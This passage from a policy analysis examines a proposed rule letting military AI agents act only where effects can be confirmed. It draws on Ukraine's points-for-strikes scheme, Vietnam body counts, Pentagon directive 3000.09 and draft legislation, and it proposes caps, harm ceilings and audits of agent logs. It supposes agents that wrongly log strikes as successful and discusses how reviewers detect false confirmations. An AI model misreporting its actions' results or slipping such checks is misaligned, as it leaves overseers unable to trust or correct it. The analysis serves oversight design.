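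Jamming is therefore the stronger evidence for the objection. It also outweighs the evidence from missile defence, where speed and confirmation coincide, because losing aircraft to the rule in one kind of combat shows that the rule has a disadvantage, however many other kinds allow both. The size of that disadvantage would depend on how much of a particular war was fought with jammers, and on how much better an AI jammer was than the fixed kind.

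### Fast strikes and slow results

Supporters of the rule can reply that striking faster doesn't bring victory sooner if the strikes miss and nobody notices. Unchecked strikes leave some threats standing, and a force that fires extra weapons to make up for possible misses runs out of them sooner. In the earlier shoot-look-shoot example, looking after the first shot saved an average of 0.7 interceptors per threat. If the same saving applied to 1,500 ground targets a day, a force that didn't look would use 1,050 more weapons each day.

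That rate is impossible for expensive weapons. The United States fired just over 1,000 Tomahawk cruise missiles in the whole Iran war, about ten times as many as it buys in a year, according to Oman Observer's *Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026), which reprinted a New York Times report. It also used more than 1,300 Patriot interceptors, about two years' production. Shells are cheaper, but Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that artillery units with AI targeting will run out of ammunition quickly unless the army also speeds up resupply. An army that is running out of ammunition gains little by approving strikes faster.

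The war also showed that a fast campaign can be slow to produce results. Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues reported in *US intelligence assesses Iran maintains significant missile launching capability, sources say* that, after five weeks and strikes on more than 12,300 targets, American intelligence assessed that about half of Iran's missile launchers were still intact. The Pentagon called the report "completely wrong". Israeli officials estimated that only 20% to 25% of the launchers were operational, because they did not count those that strikes had buried or trapped in tunnels. In May, American assessments put the surviving share of mobile launchers at about 70% and found that Iran had regained access to roughly 90% of its underground missile facilities. The American count was probably a better guide than the Israeli one to what Iran could fire a month later, though not to what it could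 fire that week.

Haste was one cause, and a shortage of bunker-busting bombs was another. American planners wanted to keep some of the few they had for a possible war in Asia, so they sealed many tunnel entrances instead of trying to destroy everything inside. With better confirmation, they would have learned sooner that Iranian crews were digging the entrances out, but they would still have been short of bombs.

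Advocates of speed can also argue that fast strikes suppress enemy fire even when they destroy nothing. The 90% fall in Iran's missile and drone attacks may have come partly from crews staying underground because they expected an air strike within minutes. Suppression lasts only as long as the strikes continue, but that may be long enough to land troops or finish a short war. A force that paused after each salvo to check what it had destroyed might give those crews time to come out and fire.

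### When both sides automate

Two fast automated forces could turn an incident into a war before any leader intervened. Suppose an AI agent on each side of a border answers every attack within 30 seconds, and the two governments need 20 minutes to reach each other by telephone. The agents would exchange 40 strikes in that time. If an officer on one side took five minutes to approve each reply, the total would fall to about seven, even if the other side did not slow down.

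This argument works only if the faster side waits for a reply before striking again. An enemy that is trying to win, rather than just reacting to attacks, may not wait. It could then make 40 strikes in 20 minutes while the slower side makes four, which is what the advocates of speed fear.

Some Chinese military writers also worry about escalation, or at least describe conditions that could lead to it. *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, a study of Chinese writings by the American research organisation CNA, found authors who expect AI to speed up the whole OODA loop and increase the advantage of moving first. Some argue that AI could make first strikes easier, and that cheap robotic systems will make war more likely by reducing its casualties and expense. If both sides expect an advantage from moving first, each has a reason to strike early in a crisis.

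Financial markets offer a small-scale precedent. On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped drive American share prices down sharply within minutes. A safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused trading in an important futures contract for five seconds, and prices soon began to recover. The pause worked because everyone trading that contract had to use the same exchange, but no comparable institution can stop two opposing armies.

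The confirmation rule would not reliably provide a pause either. An attack can be easy to confirm and still risk a wider war, as the loss of the U-2 over Cuba showed.

### Restraint that a rival cannot see

The objection assumes that the enemy would accept less human control. President Trump asserted this in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), writing that America's competitors employ military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". The memorandum gives no examples.

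China's official position, however, is that all relevant weapon systems must stay under human control. Jiang Bin, a spokesperson for its defence ministry, said this in March 2026 in response to reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI, according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). Each government thus presents the other as reckless. They have agreed, though, that humans and not AI should decide on the use of nuclear weapons, according to The Star's *China’s military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025).

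Chinese military writing is less uniform than the official statements. Iida (2022), in *PLA’s Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, found that writers in the People's Liberation Army (PLA) expected officers and AI to share command decisions, with each making up for the other's weaknesses. The US Army's training command reached a more alarming conclusion, that China aims to reduce human involvement in decisions, according to Inside Telecom's *Chinese Intelligentized Warfare Grows Stronger*. But the South China Morning Post has reported a warning in the PLA's newspaper that AI systems which flatter their users could distort commanders' judgement. An army may want machines to do more of the work because it distrusts its officers, and still distrust the machines. None of these sources shows what a Chinese drone would be permitted to do in a war.

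Russia has openly resisted outside limits on autonomous weapons. In December 2024, only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against a UN General Assembly resolution on the subject, which 166 countries supported. Russian diplomats have said that people should keep control of such weapons but that each state should choose how. Under that position, Russia could adopt or ignore something like the confirmation rule without telling anyone.

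Even a sincere promise to follow the rule would be hard to check. A drone strike looks the same from the ground whether an officer or a program chose the target. Analysts can count missile silos in satellite images, but an agent's permission to act is a software setting that a commander could change in seconds on the first day of a war. Each side may therefore drop the rule because it suspects that the other already has.

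The strength of this objection depends on the type of action. Confirming drone strikes saves ammunition and catches faulty software, so a military has reason to keep doing it even if its enemy cheats. In jamming, if only one side follows the rule, it may lose aircraft that it could otherwise have saved. Its government would be asking pilots to accept that risk for the sake of restraint that the enemy might not share and could not observe.

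## How the rule would change which actions commanders choose

Under the confirmation rule, a commander may be able to let an AI agent destroy a radar unsupervised but not jam it. Actions with visible effects need no officer's approval, so they are quicker than the alternatives and take less staff time. Commanders short of time and staff would choose them more often, sometimes when another action would have been better.

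### Jamming a radar or destroying it

Suppose several aircraft have to fly past a radar that guides anti-aircraft missiles. The commander can jam the radar for the ten minutes the aircraft need, or send a drone to destroy it. Jamming leaves the radar's crew alive, and if the radar turns out to belong to a civilian airport, most of the harm ends when the jamming stops. But its effect is hard to confirm, because nobody outside can see the crew's screens. Destruction is permanent, but a second drone can confirm it within a minute by filming the wreck.

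Suppose the commander thinks jamming the radar is better than destroying it and would accept a delay of up to six minutes to jam it. An officer takes ten minutes to approve either action. If both actions need approval, or neither does, the commander jams the radar. Under the rule, only jamming needs approval, so it takes ten minutes longer than destruction and the commander destroys the radar. The rule changes the decision whenever the commander prefers the action that is harder to confirm but would not wait for its approval.

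Approval takes longer when officers are busy. If 12 radars switch on at once and two officers share the approvals, the last approval comes after an hour. Commanders therefore face the most pressure to destroy targets at the start of a war or during a crisis, when a reversible action may be most valuable.

Destruction is often the right choice anyway. Bolkcom (2005), in *Military Suppression of Enemy Air Defenses (SEAD)*, a report for the US Congress, describes it as generally preferred, because electronic suppression protects aircraft only briefly. But military planners may already favour destruction too much, and the rule would strengthen that habit. ALSA, a US military centre that writes guidance for several services, complains that planners consider how to destroy targets such as airfields without exploring other means.

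The 1999 air campaign against Yugoslavia shows that a count of destroyed equipment can miss much of what protects aircraft. According to Bolkcom, NATO destroyed only 3 of 25 batteries of SA-6 anti-aircraft missiles and 10 of 41 missile radars, yet it lost only two aircraft in 21,111 combat sorties. Bolkcom cautions that the low losses don't prove that suppressing air defenses was solely responsible, and NATO's pilots also flew high. But jamming, and missiles fired to frighten radar crews into switching off, probably protected the aircraft more than the 13 confirmed kills did. An agent limited to confirmable actions could have helped destroy the batteries and radars, but it could not have helped with most of the jamming.

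### Ukraine's points for confirmed strikes

There is no direct evidence of how commanders would behave under the confirmation rule, but for more than two years Ukraine has rewarded its units for strikes they can prove. *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones* (Laichter, 2026) describes the Army of Drones Bonus programme, in which units submit video of their strikes and earn points for verified results. The units spend these points on drones, ground robots and electronic warfare equipment in an online market.

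People decide on these strikes. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that humans still decided whether to engage a target, even though AI helped some drones recognise targets and navigate. The scheme is therefore evidence about incentives rather than AI autonomy. It also offers equipment as the reward, whereas the confirmation rule would save a commander time.

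The standard of proof is similar to that in the example of the second drone over the fuel truck. *Ukraine's drone war gets gamified* (Shevko, 2025) reports that a crew needs footage from the attack drone as it closes in and zoomed footage of the result from another drone. Crews often lack one of the two because the attack drone's video cuts out too early or the other drone is busy directing artillery. Analysts in Kyiv then check each video and class the target as "hit" or "destroyed", according to the BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points*. The analysts are independent of the unit, but both drones may belong to it.

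The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026) reported that the full list of point values is classified. Officials have made some of them public, including several in Petrov, in *Brave1 details evolving “ePoints” systems for decentralised procurement*:

| Verified result | Points | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Soldier killed or seriously wounded | 2 or 3 at first, then 6, now 12 | BBC, Shevko, Petrov |
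| Drone operator killed | Twice as many as for an infantryman, since April 2026 | Laichter |
| Soldier captured | Ten times as many as for a kill | BBC |
| Tank immobilised | 20 | Petrov |
| Tank destroyed | 40 | Petrov |
| Multiple rocket launcher destroyed | Up to 50 | BBC |

A destroyed tank was once worth as much as 20 dead soldiers, and it is now worth about three.

*Nearly 820,000 Targets Hit and 240,000 Russians Eliminated* (ArmyInform, 2026) gives the number of targets Ukraine recorded as hit under the programme in 2025. *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback* (Averre, 2026) reports that monthly drone hits then rose from about 105,800 in January 2026 to 257,264 in October, though a hit target was not necessarily destroyed. At October's rate of about 8,300 hits a day, 35 reviewers working eight-hour shifts could keep up if each hit took two minutes to check. Confirmation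 on this scale is therefore fairly cheap, but it isn't necessarily quick. In 2025 the programme totalled each unit's score at the end of the month, which is soon enough for allocating drones but too late for stopping a faulty agent.

### What the points did to target choice

Shevko reports that early in the scheme, some crews chased armoured vehicles while Russian infantry came dangerously close. Ukraine's commanders responded by raising the reward for hitting infantry. Mykhailo Fedorov, the minister behind the scheme, told the BBC that when officials change the values, "we can see how motivation changes".

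Ukraine's Ministry of Defence also says, in *Over 181,000 drones, UGVs, EW systems and other equipment were supplied*, that raising the points for killing or seriously wounding soldiers brought measurable improvements, and it reports a record of more than 35,300 such casualties in March 2026. The Guardian's *Ukrainian computer game-style drone attack system goes ‘viral’* attributes part of a doubling in Russian casualties between October 2024 and September 2025 to the increase from six points to 12.

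It is hard to tell how much of this the points caused. Russia was sending more small groups of infantry forward over the same period, which gave drone crews more soldiers to attack. It is also unclear when the reward doubled. Shevko mentions the 12-point reward in June 2025, Laichter dates the doubling to September, and the ministry's account implies about October. If the reward doubled in September or later, that can explain little of a rise in casualties that had already happened.

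Soldiers' accounts are better evidence of what happened within units. A drone pilot told Shevko that his regiment flew missions 10 to 15 kilometres behind Russian lines that earned no points because nobody could confirm the results. This is the closest parallel to the confirmation rule, since how hard a strike is to film has little to do with its military value. But the regiment was evidently still flying those missions, so it had not let the incentive override its judgement. A soldier called Dymytro told the BBC that units spent too much time claiming each other's hits, and that some attacked already disabled vehicles to earn more points.

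According to Shevko, some units also kept intelligence from their neighbours or moved drones away from quiet parts of the front. Colonel Yuriy Fedorenko, who commands a drone regiment, blamed a minority of selfish commanders and not the scheme. He may be right, but a points scheme gives such commanders more to gain from acting selfishly.

Other critics thought the points favoured the wrong targets. Oleksandr Karpiuk, an officer and drone pilot, complained in 2025 that an infantryman was worth up to 12 points and a skilled drone operator only 3.2, and that crews no longer had an incentive to find air-defence systems. The ministry has since made drone operators worth twice as much as infantrymen. On 4 December 2026 it announced that short-range air-defence units would earn five times as many points for shooting down a jet-powered attack drone as for an ordinary propeller-driven one.

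By 2026, changes to Ukraine's e-Points scheme seemed to be steering drone crews towards more difficult targets. Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War said that units now had a reason to attack barracks and trucks more than 100 kilometres from the front (Low, 2026, *Ukraine's "e-Points" Are Steering Drone Teams Towards Higher Value Targets*, reprinted from Business Insider). A former drone pilot agreed that the points were "absolutely" changing what soldiers attacked. Ukraine also had new drones and better planning by then, so the points may not fully explain the shift.

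Rewarding confirmed strikes therefore need not push units towards easy targets, as long as someone keeps adjusting the rewards. The confirmation rule includes no such adjustment. A class of action either passes or fails, and a commander saves as much time by automating a trivial strike as by automating an important one.

The published lists of rewarded activities don't include jamming. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine just doubled rewards for eliminating Russian drone operators* lists strikes, reconnaissance, logistics, mine-laying and evacuation, and the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Updated e-Points system* adds snipers, mobile air-defence crews and army aviation. Units can buy jammers with their points but apparently can't earn points by using them. We would expect this if the distortion argument is right, although the scheme began as a drone programme and the ministry may reward jamming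 without saying so.

### The body count in Vietnam

The Vietnam War had no clear front line, so US commanders measured progress by the number of enemy dead. Units counted their own kills, and their officers' careers depended partly on the totals. When the retired general Douglas Kinnard surveyed Army generals who had served there, about 60% said the body count was often inflated.

The count also encouraged units to kill noncombatants. During Operation Speedy Express in the Mekong Delta, from December 1968 to May 1969, the 9th Infantry Division reported nearly 10,900 enemy dead but captured only 748 weapons. Some fighters may have hidden or lost their weapons, but a ratio of about 15 bodies to each weapon suggests that many of the dead were unarmed. An internal Army inquiry later estimated that the operation had caused 5,000 to 7,000 civilian casualties.

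If someone outside the unit reviewed video of its strikes, the unit would find it much harder to invent bodies or count them twice. Two US Army lawyers argue in the Lieber Institute's *Ready Soldier One* (2025) that video can also help deter unlawful attacks, because investigators can examine it afterwards. However, they note that a unit trying to earn points might attack on incomplete intelligence, and that Ukrainian units might be free to withhold footage of questionable strikes. A reviewer who sees only the videos a unit submits can't find the strikes it left out.

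Even commanders who count enemy losses honestly can be measuring the wrong thing. General William Westmoreland, who commanded American forces in Vietnam until 1968, hoped to reach a "crossover point" at which the enemy lost soldiers faster than it could replace them. President Volodymyr Zelensky set a similar goal in January 2026, when he called about 50,000 Russian losses a month the "optimal level" because they would exceed reinforcements, The Washington Post reported. Michael Kofman, a military analyst, told the newspaper that killing Russian infantry would not be enough to win the war. Better video of the deaths would not settle whether they help win it.

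In UNITED24 Media's *Russian troops face logistics lockdown under Ukrainian drone barrages*, Fedorov says that the more Russian logistics Ukraine destroys, the fewer assaults Russia makes. The number of assaults is a more useful measure than the number of burnt trucks because it is closer to what Ukraine cares about, though Russia may also attack less for other reasons, such as bad weather.

### The incentive to build better sensors

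The rule would also give armed forces a reason to find ways to confirm the effects of more actions. Suppose an officer spends ten minutes approving each use of a jammer, and a force jams 60 times a day. A sensor that reliably confirmed the effect would let the AI jam without that approval, saving officers ten hours a day. Commanders would also not need to destroy radars instead of jamming them just to avoid the wait.

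Ukraine has already extended verification beyond attacks. ArmyInform's *DELTA expands* (2026) reports that the military's DELTA software began to verify supply runs by ground robots. In two weeks of December 2025, 82 units joined and the system verified 4,300 runs. It had also verified about 60 evacuations by robot, which earn a unit 70 to 120 points for each wounded person. An evacuation can earn more points than destroying two tanks, so a scheme based on confirmation doesn't have to favour destruction.

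Unlike a delivery, however, jamming usually isn't easy to film. *BLADE* describes a programme, now ended, in which the US research agency DARPA worked on software to jam unfamiliar enemy radio links and assess the damage from observable changes in their signals. For example, if a radio keeps repeating the same message, the jamming is probably working. Chombeau (2021), a writer on electronic warfare, argues that non-kinetic effects, meaning those achieved without physical force, have no accepted measures of battle damage and never will. That seems too strong for a drone that crashes in plain view, but it may hold for a radar crew that doesn't fire. In *Operational Assessment and Reflections in the Information Environment*, the US Air Force's information-warfare staff call a similar problem "proving the negative", because a planned enemy action that never happens leaves little to observe.

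Commanders would probably shift from jamming to destroying targets before sensors that can confirm jamming become available, because they can make that switch in an afternoon, while a new sensor may take years to develop. Militaries might also spend their sensor budgets on confirming strikes instead. A few more camera drones would let agents carry out more strikes almost at once, whereas research on confirming jamming might fail, so a military looking for quick results would buy the drones. This would make strikes even easier to automate than jamming and push commanders further toward them.

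### How to find out which effect is larger

A war game could measure how much the rule distorts commanders' choices. Before the game, a panel of experienced officers who know nothing about the rule would choose the best action in each of 100 situations. Half of the participating staffs would play under the rule, and the other half would need approval for every action. If the panel preferred jamming in 40 situations, and staffs chose destruction in 8 of those without the rule but 20 with it, the rule would have caused 12 worse choices.

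The organisers could then repeat the game with a sensor that confirms jamming. If the staffs under the rule chose destruction in only 10 of the 40 situations, the sensor would have removed 10 of the 12 worse choices. The severity of the remaining two would still matter, because one might involve destroying a radar on an empty hill and the other a radar beside a hospital.

Ukraine's records could provide evidence from a real war. Researchers with access to them could use the exact date of each points change to compare targets whose points had just risen with targets whose points had stayed the same. They could also compare units that had joined since the pilot began in August 2024 with units that had not yet joined. Nearly 95% of drone units now take part, so few remain for comparison. The records might also leave out the strikes that crews considered and rejected, which would be the most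 direct evidence of distortion.

Neither study would show whether a military would pay for better sensors. To find out, a military would have to adopt the rule and publish each year what it spent on confirming the effects of strikes and, separately, of jamming and cyberattacks, along with how many new action classes of each kind had qualified for autonomy. If almost all the new classes after five years were strikes, the incentive to build sensors would have done little to offset the distortion toward strikes.

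## How the rule could be amended and fitted to present policy

The main existing and proposed limits on autonomous weapons mostly concern what happens up to the moment of attack. This may reflect how armed forces divide their work. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) condenses published military doctrines into four phases: setting goals, choosing targets, attacking them and assessing the results. It places autonomous weapons only in the attack phase. The confirmation rule would make permission to use autonomy in that phase depend on whether the results could be confirmed in the assessment phase.

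### The Pentagon's directive

The Pentagon first issued its policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original, comments on the revised text in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*. The directive's central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase it leaves undefined. A weapon must also complete its attacks within a time and an area that match its commander's intentions, or else stop or ask an operator. Checking this takes only the time and location of the attacks, so a weapon that stayed within both limits would satisfy that provision even if it missed every target.

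Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. A weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. This comes close to granting permission by class of action, since a drone approved for open roads might need another review before hunting vehicles in a forest.

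The directive lets an autonomous weapon defend a base or a crewed ship against an urgent or overwhelming attack without senior review, provided that an operator supervises the weapon and it targets equipment, not people. It also exempts non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, which appears to include jamming a radar, and it does not cover cyber capabilities at all. American policy is therefore most permissive about jamming and cyberattacks, where the confirmation rule is strictest. The directive is mainly meant to prevent attacks on the wrong targets, while the confirmation rule is meant to prevent errors that nobody notices.

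Some of the directive's provisions do require information about effects. Testers must assess a weapon under realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures, and someone must monitor it in service for changes that could make it fail. The operator of a supervised weapon must be able to stop it "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", which is hard without seeing the damage. But the directive sets no deadline for learning what a strike did, and it doesn't prohibit the next strike if no report arrives.

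In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to the White House. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline. Yearly reviews would give officials regular chances to add a limit on how long confirmation can take. The 2023 text already makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for developing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, and the limit could be one of them.

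### The Senate committee's text

Congress may write parts of the directive into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defence bill for fiscal 2027 on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would require autonomous weapons to have human supervision, a means of stopping them and adequate monitoring data for the people in control. It would also require the military to record the data and logic behind each choice of target, and to keep a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

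This is closer to the confirmation rule than the directive is, but "monitoring data" could mean video of the target or just the drone's position and battery level. The targeting records would help an investigator find out why an agent chose a truck, but not whether the truck was destroyed. The incident record has a more basic weakness, because it can list only failures that somebody has noticed. If an agent wrongly logs a truck as destroyed and nobody checks, the error will not appear in the record.

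The draft would also ban the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". This ban is based on the harm an action could do, so it would apply no matter how easily satellites could detect the explosion. It doesn't extend to choosing nuclear targets, which a separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would have covered.

None of this is law yet. The committee approved the bill by 18 votes to 9, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reports that in July Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's version in protest at the war in Iran, and the House then passed its own by 216 votes to 212. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke,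 2026) still compared the House's bill with the committee's draft, which suggests that the full Senate had not yet passed its own version.

### The Red Cross and the Geneva talks

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty on autonomous weapons. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* calls for a ban on those that target people and those whose functioning and effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. The ICRC would restrict the rest by type of target, duration, area and scale, and keep them away from civilians. A person would have to supervise them and be able to switch them off in time.

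The ICRC's proposal relies heavily on predicting effects before the attack. A commander would have to judge in advance whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful. That could prevent the first error, which confirming effects afterwards cannot do. The requirement would also be hard to apply to a language-model agent that sets its own sub-goals, even if its effects were closely observed. The proposal doesn't require anyone to measure the result of one strike before permitting the next, though a supervisor would need some view of the results to know when to intervene.

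A treaty is at least two years away. On 21 November 2026, a week of UN-backed talks in Geneva ended with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Seven countries had proposed opening negotiations on a rulebook, but the talks work by consensus, so any country can block a decision. The agreement places no new limits on weapons and does not require any information about their effects. A government that wanted the confirmation rule would therefore have to adopt it alone, at least at first.

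### Four amendments

Four changes would address most of the objections to the rule, each at a price:

| Amendment | Objection it answers | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A ceiling on the harm of a single action | A confirmable action can be catastrophic | Officers must approve many lawful strikes, and estimates of harm can be wrong |
| A cap on unconfirmed actions, in place of yes-or-no permission | The rule is too slow and favours destruction over jamming | Agents may take some actions whose effects nobody ever learns |
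| The same cap for actions that people approve at machine speed | Humans can't confirm the excluded actions either | Commanders lose pace or need more officers |
| Emergency use of excluded actions, with later review | The enemy gains the faster tempo by attacking sensors | Commanders may stretch the meaning of "emergency" |

**The ceiling on harm** is needed because total harm depends on how much harm each wrong action does as well as how many there are. A draft bill published by the U.S. Senate (2026) sorts weapons into two levels by the risk to life if they fail: little or none, and moderate to high. That is too coarse, because a missile that might kill two people in a truck would probably share the upper level with one that might kill 290 in an airliner. A ceiling set in expected deaths would separate them. Combined with a cap on unconfirmed actions, it would also give a commander a rough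 worst case. If no mistake can kill more than five people and no more than ten actions await confirmation, mistakes not yet detected by the sensors could kill about 50. This figure excludes errors the sensors cannot detect, such as a correctly reported hit on the wrong building.

A limit on deaths does not prevent escalation, so officials would also have to exclude some targets, such as a nuclear power's early-warning radars, from every approved class.

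A cap on how many unconfirmed actions an agent can have at once removes the sharp line between allowed and excluded actions. The agent could take a few slow-to-confirm actions and many quick ones, because quick reports free up places almost at once. Whether this works depends partly on how long an action holds its place if it never produces a clear report. If the limit is a day, an agent with a cap of ten can take ten such actions a day, and the force still has a reason to check the results, because a report frees the place sooner.

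The rule would also need to define what counts as one action. An AI jammer would reach its cap within seconds if each change of signal counted, so it makes more sense to count the whole attempt to jam one radar. But a commander could abuse a loose definition by calling a night's bombing a single action, so the definition should limit each action to one target and a fixed length of time.

**Extending the cap to hurried approvals** would close a gap in present policy. The directive classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if an operator has selected its targets, however quickly, and exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review. The ICRC's paper also excludes decision-support systems. Undetected errors accumulate faster when strikes are faster, whether a person or a machine decides, so a military could count toward the cap every strike that an officer approved in less than, say, five minutes.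 Slower approvals need not require many staff. Four officers on duty around the clock could have given each of the roughly 1,000 targets struck on the first day of the 2026 war against Iran more than five minutes.

The emergency exception is the easiest to abuse. The directive already allows the deputy secretary of defence to waive senior review for "urgent military need", and Scharre notes that any one of the officials named can now ask for the waiver. The provision requires no later review. A narrower exception would cover only defence against weapons already approaching, expire after a few minutes and require an outside review after each use. It would cover a ship's captain under missile attack, but not a commander who is short of officers.

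### Five seconds to decide

A rival proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, would have Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. It would not require anyone to check the result of the strike. Commanders could waive the minimum if they notified Congress, and urgent defensive systems would be exempt.

The group argues that people need at least about three seconds to form even a basic picture of a situation, and that extra time helps little after about seven. Its sources include a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars, but seeing whether a road is clear is much easier than telling from a screen whether a building has become a school. The group itself describes five seconds as the lower end of what is possible, and also says that an operator can't process and override a recommendation when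 an engagement lasts ten seconds or less.

Requiring five seconds per approval does very little to limit the pace of strikes, because one officer could still approve 720 an hour. If reports took an hour to arrive, 720 strikes would be unconfirmed at any time, compared with ten under the cap. Because five seconds is so short, approving 1,500 strikes a day would take only about two hours of an officer's time.

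The five-second minimum decision time has an advantage over confirmation, because an officer might use it to stop the first mistake. But time helps only if the officer understands what an order will do. After a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado in 2003, the US Army put its launchers on standby so that firing would require a deliberate human step. Before the second accident, an officer ordered launchers back to "ready", apparently as a preparation, which automatically triggered an engagement. A longer pause before the order might not have helped. A military could adopt both the minimum and a cap, since the minimum acts before a strike and the cap acts after it.

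### A specimen clause

The four amendments could be combined as follows, with numbers that a military would have to set separately for each class of action:

> An AI agent may take actions in an approved class without a human decision on each if the worst plausible mistake would kill no more than five people. One action means force or jamming against one target for up to ten minutes. No more than ten actions may await independent confirmation at once. This count includes actions by all units that share a model or target database, and all actions that a person approved in under five minutes. An action with no clear report stays in the count for 24 hours. The agent must stop if it hits the wrong kind of target or fails six times in a row. A unit under attack may exceed the limit of ten for 15 minutes, but only against weapons approaching it. It must keep all records, and reviewers from outside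 the unit must examine them within a week.

An officer who spends at least five minutes on a decision can still approve an action beyond the cap or above the ceiling, subject to the law and to orders.

### Case one: a drone swarm attacking a ship

Suppose 60 attack drones approach a warship over five minutes, and an agent controls the ship's guns. The first difficulty is that if the class is "approaching aircraft", the worst plausible mistake is shooting down an airliner, as happened with Iran Air Flight 655. That exceeds the ceiling, so the agent would not be allowed to fire at all. The class therefore has to be narrower. It could be small, low-flying aircraft within three kilometres, with their size checked by a sensor other than the gun's radar.

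The cap causes little trouble. If each shot and its confirmation take ten seconds, an average of two actions are outstanding. Against a burst of 30 drones, the agent would have to engage ten at a time. At 50 metres a second, the last ten would come a kilometre closer before the agent engaged them, even if every shot hit. A navy running the same software on several ships would need a higher cap, because five ships under similar attacks would average ten outstanding actions in total.

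The number of consecutive failures that stops the agent also has to suit the weapon. If 70% of shots succeed, there is about a 70% chance of three misses in a row by luck somewhere in a series of 60. A limit of three would probably shut down a working gun during an attack. A limit of six would reduce the chance of this to about 3%.

Suppose that one drone destroys the camera that confirms the kills. The gun reaches the cap after ten more actions, and the captain has no time to approve the rest one by one. The emergency provision lets the gun keep firing for 15 minutes at anything in the approved class approaching the ship. The ceiling still applies, so the agent can't shoot at larger aircraft. The result would be much the same under present policy, since the directive exempts this kind of supervised defence from senior review and the five-second proposal exempts it too. The clause adds the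 second sensor and the later review.

### Case two: an agent running a jamming plan

Suppose instead that an agent has to jam 12 radars so that aircraft can fly past them. The ceiling rules out frequencies that civilian air traffic control uses, because a mistake there could contribute to a crash. It covers only deaths that the jamming might cause, because if it also covered deaths that the jamming might fail to prevent, no agent could defend anything valuable.

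The agent starts jamming ten radars at once and asks officers to approve jamming the other two. If two officers each take ten minutes to approve a request, the last radar is jammed after ten minutes. Under the original rule, all 12 would have needed approval, and the last would have been jammed after an hour. If a missile then heads for one of the aircraft, the emergency provision lets that aircraft's AI jammer respond even though the cap has been reached. The jammer changes its signal 40 times in 20 seconds, which counts as one action.

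The benefit shrinks after the first raid. Suppose three of the ten radars guide missiles that fly wide of jammed aircraft, and another aircraft records this. The other seven crews never fire, so nobody can tell whether the jamming worked, and those seven actions hold their places for 24 hours. The agent then has only three free places for a second raid that evening, and officers need 50 minutes to approve jamming the other nine radars. The commander is again tempted to destroy radars, because destroying them would free their places within a minute. The ceiling offsets this a little, since destroying a radar beside houses would need an officer's approval, while jamming it might not.

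The clause would still be much stricter about jamming than the 2023 directive, so air forces would probably resist it. They could ask for a higher cap, which is reasonable if most failed jamming means, at worst, that the force must try again, but less reasonable if pilots rely on the jamming to stay alive.

### Who would check compliance

The program that grants and withdraws the agent's permission would enforce most of the clause by refusing an eleventh unconfirmed action, but people would still have to check the program and the evidence it accepts. Nguyen and Horowitz write in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that Trump's 2026 memorandum places accountability for military AI in the chain of command rather than with outside regulators. That arrangement suits the emergency provision poorly, because the commander who benefits from an exception may also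 supervise the people reviewing it.

The Pentagon's inspector general could review emergencies and sample ordinary strikes, and the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, could measure the sensors' errors in each class. The Senate committee's draft gives DOT&E a large role in testing autonomous weapons, but the Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. The congressional defence committees could receive the number of emergencies and the reviewers' findings.

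The reviewers would need the agent's commands, the permission program's log, the raw sensor data with its original timestamps, and a record of how long each officer spent on each approval. They should also compare the logs with records that the agent can't alter. If a unit's stores are 50 missiles short and its log lists 45 launches, somebody has to account for the other five. Jamming uses no ammunition, so to check it the reviewers would need recordings from a separate radio receiver.

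Reviewers could not watch every video, but a sample would reveal a serious problem. If 10% of a unit's confirmations were false and reviewers recognised every false one they saw, a random sample of 50 would miss the problem only about 0.5% of the time. If 2% were false, the same sample would miss it 36% of the time, and reviewers would need about 150 videos to have a 95% chance of finding at least one false confirmation. They should draw the sample from all the agent's actions, including those marked "not determined", not just from videos the unit chose to submit.
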